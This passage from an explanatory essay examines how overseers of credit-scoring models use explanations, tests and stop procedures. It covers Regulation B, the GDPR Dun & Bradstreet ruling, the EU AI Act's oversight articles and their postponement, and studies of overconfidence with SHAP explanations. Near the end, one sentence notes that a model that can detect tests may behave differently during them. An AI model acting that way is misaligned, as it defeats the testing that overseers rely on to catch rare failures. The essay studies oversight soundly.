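| Official who permits release | "Serious failures will be rare enough, and staff can stop or undo them" | Test results against pass marks set in advance, and trials of the monitoring and the stop procedure | When real use will resemble the tests and staff can reverse errors in time |
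| Regulator | "This lender does, or does not, comply with the law" | Decisions by group, the regulator's own runs of the model, and the lender's records | Often to prove a breach, but rarely to rule one out |
| Loan example: validator | "Decisions depend on income for new customers and on repayment record for existing ones" | Correct predictions for all eight kinds of applicant | Enough, because there are no other possible inputs |

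An overseer can know enough for one role but not for another. The reviewer who saw only new customers' files could correctly tell a new customer that a higher income would have reversed a refusal. But the reviewer could not validate the model, because the income rule is wrong for two of the eight kinds of applicant.

A reviewer of single decisions has to recognise the model's mistakes. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that a lender has trouble detecting and correcting errors in an opaque credit score. If a model makes the wrong decision about 50 of 1,000 applicants and a reviewer reverses 100 decisions at random, about five reversals correct an error and 95 create a new one, so the total rises from 50 errors to about 140. Reversals reduce errors only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. An explanation can help the reviewer find wrong decisions,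 as can phoning the applicant.

The official who approves a model's release may never read an explanation of an individual decision. But they need to know what the tests covered, because a summary that correctly describes 95% of the model's decisions may still miss half of its refusals.

A regulator has more reason than the others to distrust the lender's explanations, since a lender can disguise its model. The regulator can change only an applicant's ethnicity and run the model again instead of relying on those explanations.

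### Reasons owed to the person affected

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender considered, but does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore give "income" as a reason without stating what income would have been enough.

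The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can, for example, compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. SHAP values make a similar comparison. In the loan model, the new customer with a low income and a bad repayment record has SHAP values of −0.375 for income and −0.125 for repayment record. A lender that reported every negative value would give both as reasons. But the model ignores new customers' repayment records, so the second reason would arguably break the rule about factors actually considered.

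The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

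According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

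The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful, since a plausible story about some other procedure would not meet the standard. The ruling also excludes the complete but unreadable explanations that Erasmus and colleagues accept, such as a list of a network's weights. But the company still writes the explanation, and a customer who cannot run the model has little way to check it.

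Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects. They can ask the organisation using the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions that relied on the high-risk systems listed in the Act, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR ruling is likely to remain important for borrowers.

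### Oversight of the whole system

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to supply the system in a form that enables these people, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
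- stay alert to the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Nothing in this list requires an explanation of how the model works. A supervisor could learn a system's limitations from test results, and the Act treats interpretation tools as one example of what may help them understand an output. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. For the loan model, the obvious groups would be new and existing customers.

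Article 9 requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting it on the market. A provider therefore cannot see that a summary or a model scored 95% and then decide that 95% is good enough. But the Act only requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose, so a provider could still set a high threshold for overall accuracy and none for refusals.

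These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so providers still lack an official standard for what effective human oversight involves.

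The date for Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. That includes Article 14 but not Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter, where the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. However, the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A refused borrower would probably have difficulty using Article 86 before December 2027, although the GDPR already applies.

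### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

Someone who accepts a refusal may want to know what to change before applying again, while someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs grounds for reversing it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that common explanations are poor at providing those grounds.

They hold the lender to its own standard. Let x be the applicant's true features, p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender doesn't know p or always have the correct x, so it uses a model's estimate p̂ and the recorded features x̃:

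- decision that the features warrant: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

If the two differ, the applicant has good grounds for a reversal. The difficulty is to show that they differ for this applicant.

Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved them at £30,100. The applicant objects that such similar people should receive the same decision. Even if they are right, the mistake could be the approval at £30,100 rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and anchors. When an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, such as that asking for a larger loan should not improve someone's chances, the conflict shows at most that the model makes an error for the applicant or someone similar. Most models make some errors, so the lender has little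 reason to reverse this decision.

They identify three kinds of evidence that do give the lender a reason. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models on the same data, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70% of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30% are wrong, so a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This assumes that the recorded features are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The argument has two weaknesses. The figure would be the same if the lender's model had approved the applicant, and the lender can reply that most of the models support its refusal. The argument is strongest when the models split almost evenly.

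The second kind of evidence is an error in the recorded features. If the loan model refuses an existing customer because the lender confused their repayment record with that of someone with the same name, rerunning the model with the correct record reverses the decision. To reject this evidence, the lender would have to question its own model. A wrong income in the same file would also be an error, but correcting it would not change the decision.

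The third is relevant information that the model never received. An existing customer with a bad record might show that all the missed payments date from a stay in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender that uses additional evidence optimally can expect no more wrong decisions than before, and usually fewer. In practice the applicant has to persuade a person that the information matters, because the model has no input for it.

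Explanations remain useful under these arguments, but their role is smaller. A customer given a faithful explanation that cites the repayment record knows which entry to check first. Freiesleben and colleagues also exclude ethical and legal objections to a decision from their argument. If changing only the applicant's ethnicity would reverse the outcome, that counterfactual may be a strong ground for complaint, even without evidence about whether the applicant would have repaid.

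Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence, partly because Article 22 lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. They acknowledge that training many models, opening a model to queries and answering every submission could be expensive and reveal company secrets. They reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender that can't support this right should perhaps not automate the decision.

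Other legal work agrees that explanations alone are not enough, but differs on how much they contribute. Mike (2026) considers explainable AI legally necessary for people to contest decisions, but insufficient without real human oversight and other safeguards. *An uninterpretable right* accepts that explanations can help auditors but rejects them as a legal foundation for accountability, because methods such as counterfactuals do not show that a decision was justified. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise distinguish transparency about a system from transparency about the rationale for its use. For example, telling a loan applicant "The model refused you because of your repayment record" describes the system, while the rationale would include why the lender thinks past repayment predicts future repayment.

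People who help others contest decisions seem to want more than a list of reasons. *Humans in the contestability loop* presents and evaluates interfaces designed for social counsellors whose clients face administrative decisions. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to interactive tools for exploring a model's predictions.

### Whether people understand as much as they think

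An overseer may sincerely report that they understand a model and be wrong. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers. The participants played private lenders on a website that predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees but used only seven features, each with a few possible values, so there were only 384 possible inputs.

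Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with every feature shaded by its SHAP value. They could load more requests and try out invented ones. They then described in writing how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and saw which answers were right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before any explanation | Not measured | 4.33 |
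| Rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Share who ended with a lower rating than after exploring | 63% | 72% |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Correct answers expected from guessing | 1.86 | 1.86 |

Participants did better than chance, but most had overestimated their understanding. Writing a description significantly lowered their ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, whose members also spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations. Answering the questions didn't lower the average rating in either group. Participants became less confident when they saw how many answers they had got wrong, so an overseer who practises on cases without learning the results may stay overconfident.

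Six participants in the moderated group also thought aloud. All of them noticed that features affected one another, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. The loan reviewer similarly overlooked customer status.

The study is a limited test of SHAP. All participants saw the explanations before answering the eight questions, so the results cannot show how much the explanations helped. The participants were also lay people who had at most ten minutes to explore the model, whereas a loan officer might use it for years.

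Experts can be overconfident too. In the summer of 2020, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, a study led from the University of Washington and Microsoft, interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools. Nine of them had used SHAP, and all ten relied on rankings of features by mean absolute attribution score at some point in their work. Seven of them then took part in a second interview of about an hour. They examined a model that predicted either income or risk of death, first with the usual ranking and then with three more:

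- the range, or the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values
- the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the three most important

In the income model, profit from selling assets ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower mean but was among the top three for 34%.

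After seeing all four rankings, participants became less certain that they understood the model. One said this had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another was no longer sure which ranking to trust. Participants had detailed plots of the SHAP values from the start, but Okeson and colleagues found that these were not enough to prevent overconfidence. Participants also worried that comparing rankings would take too long in ordinary work.

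This was a small set of interviews without a control group, and every participant saw the single ranking first. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict the models better afterwards, so their greater uncertainty may have been justified caution or partly confusion. Three participants also looked for features that ranked highly in every list, and became more confident when they found them. In the loan example, customer status comes last by mean absolute value and by range, and it is not the most important feature for any applicant. A developer who compared these rankings would become more confident that status hardly matters, even though it determines which other feature the model uses.

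Gajcin and colleagues' 2025 study is another reason to measure understanding directly. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful than an older method's, but they did not predict verdicts significantly better with them.

An organisation could therefore test its overseers as it tests a summary, by asking them to predict held-out decisions. The questions have to cover the cases the role involves. The loan reviewer with the mistaken income rule would get full marks if tested only on new customers. The test also needs enough questions, because someone who guesses on eight yes-or-no decisions has a 14% chance of getting at least six right. On Chromik and colleagues' harder questions, a guesser would get three or more right over a quarter of the time, so a typical participant's score is weak evidence of that person's understanding, even though the group as a whole did better than chance.

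### Whether oversight needs explanations or only testing and the power to intervene

Some people argue that overseers can do without explanations if they have reliable tests and a way to stop the system. Durán and Jongsma, for example, hold that doctors may trust a medical system with a good record. The AI Act sometimes relies on checking an output instead of explaining it. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily traits, Article 14 generally forbids acting on the match until two competent people have separately verified it.

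The mathematical results strengthen this case. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of this type can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple, and prove one version for data in tables. They consider this a problem in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to be able to rely on explanations. Explanations can also give people false confidence. Chromik and colleagues' online participants felt that they understood the model better after seeing SHAP values, but then answered only a third of the questions correctly.

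An overseer who can stop a model also needs to know when to stop it. Someone who knows only that the model gets 95% of decisions right can't tell which 5% are wrong. Testers can narrow the search by measuring error rates for different groups, but they have to think of the groups first. An explanation that mentions customer status might prompt them to test new and existing customers separately.

Tests can also have the same fault as the model. Testing the pneumonia models on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, but people who read the rule could question it. A trial that withheld intensive care from patients with asthma might also have exposed the fault, but it would have endangered those patients.

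Finally, a lender has a legal duty to give refused applicants its reasons, however accurate its model has been. Even if the model is right about 99% of applicants, a refused applicant may be in the other 1%.

How far testing can replace explanation depends largely on how rare and reversible failures are. If a lender can spot and correct a wrong refusal within a week, it can reasonably rely on tests, monitoring and appeals. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the overseer may need to know that it happens less than once in a million uses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million representative tests without a failure, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently during them. Even incomplete evidence about how the model works is then useful because it can reveal a danger that the tests missed, though it cannot rule out danger unless it covers every part of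 the model that matters.

When neither kind of evidence is good enough, the official can permit a narrower use. A lender that has checked its model only on new customers could let the model decide their applications and have staff decide those from existing customers.
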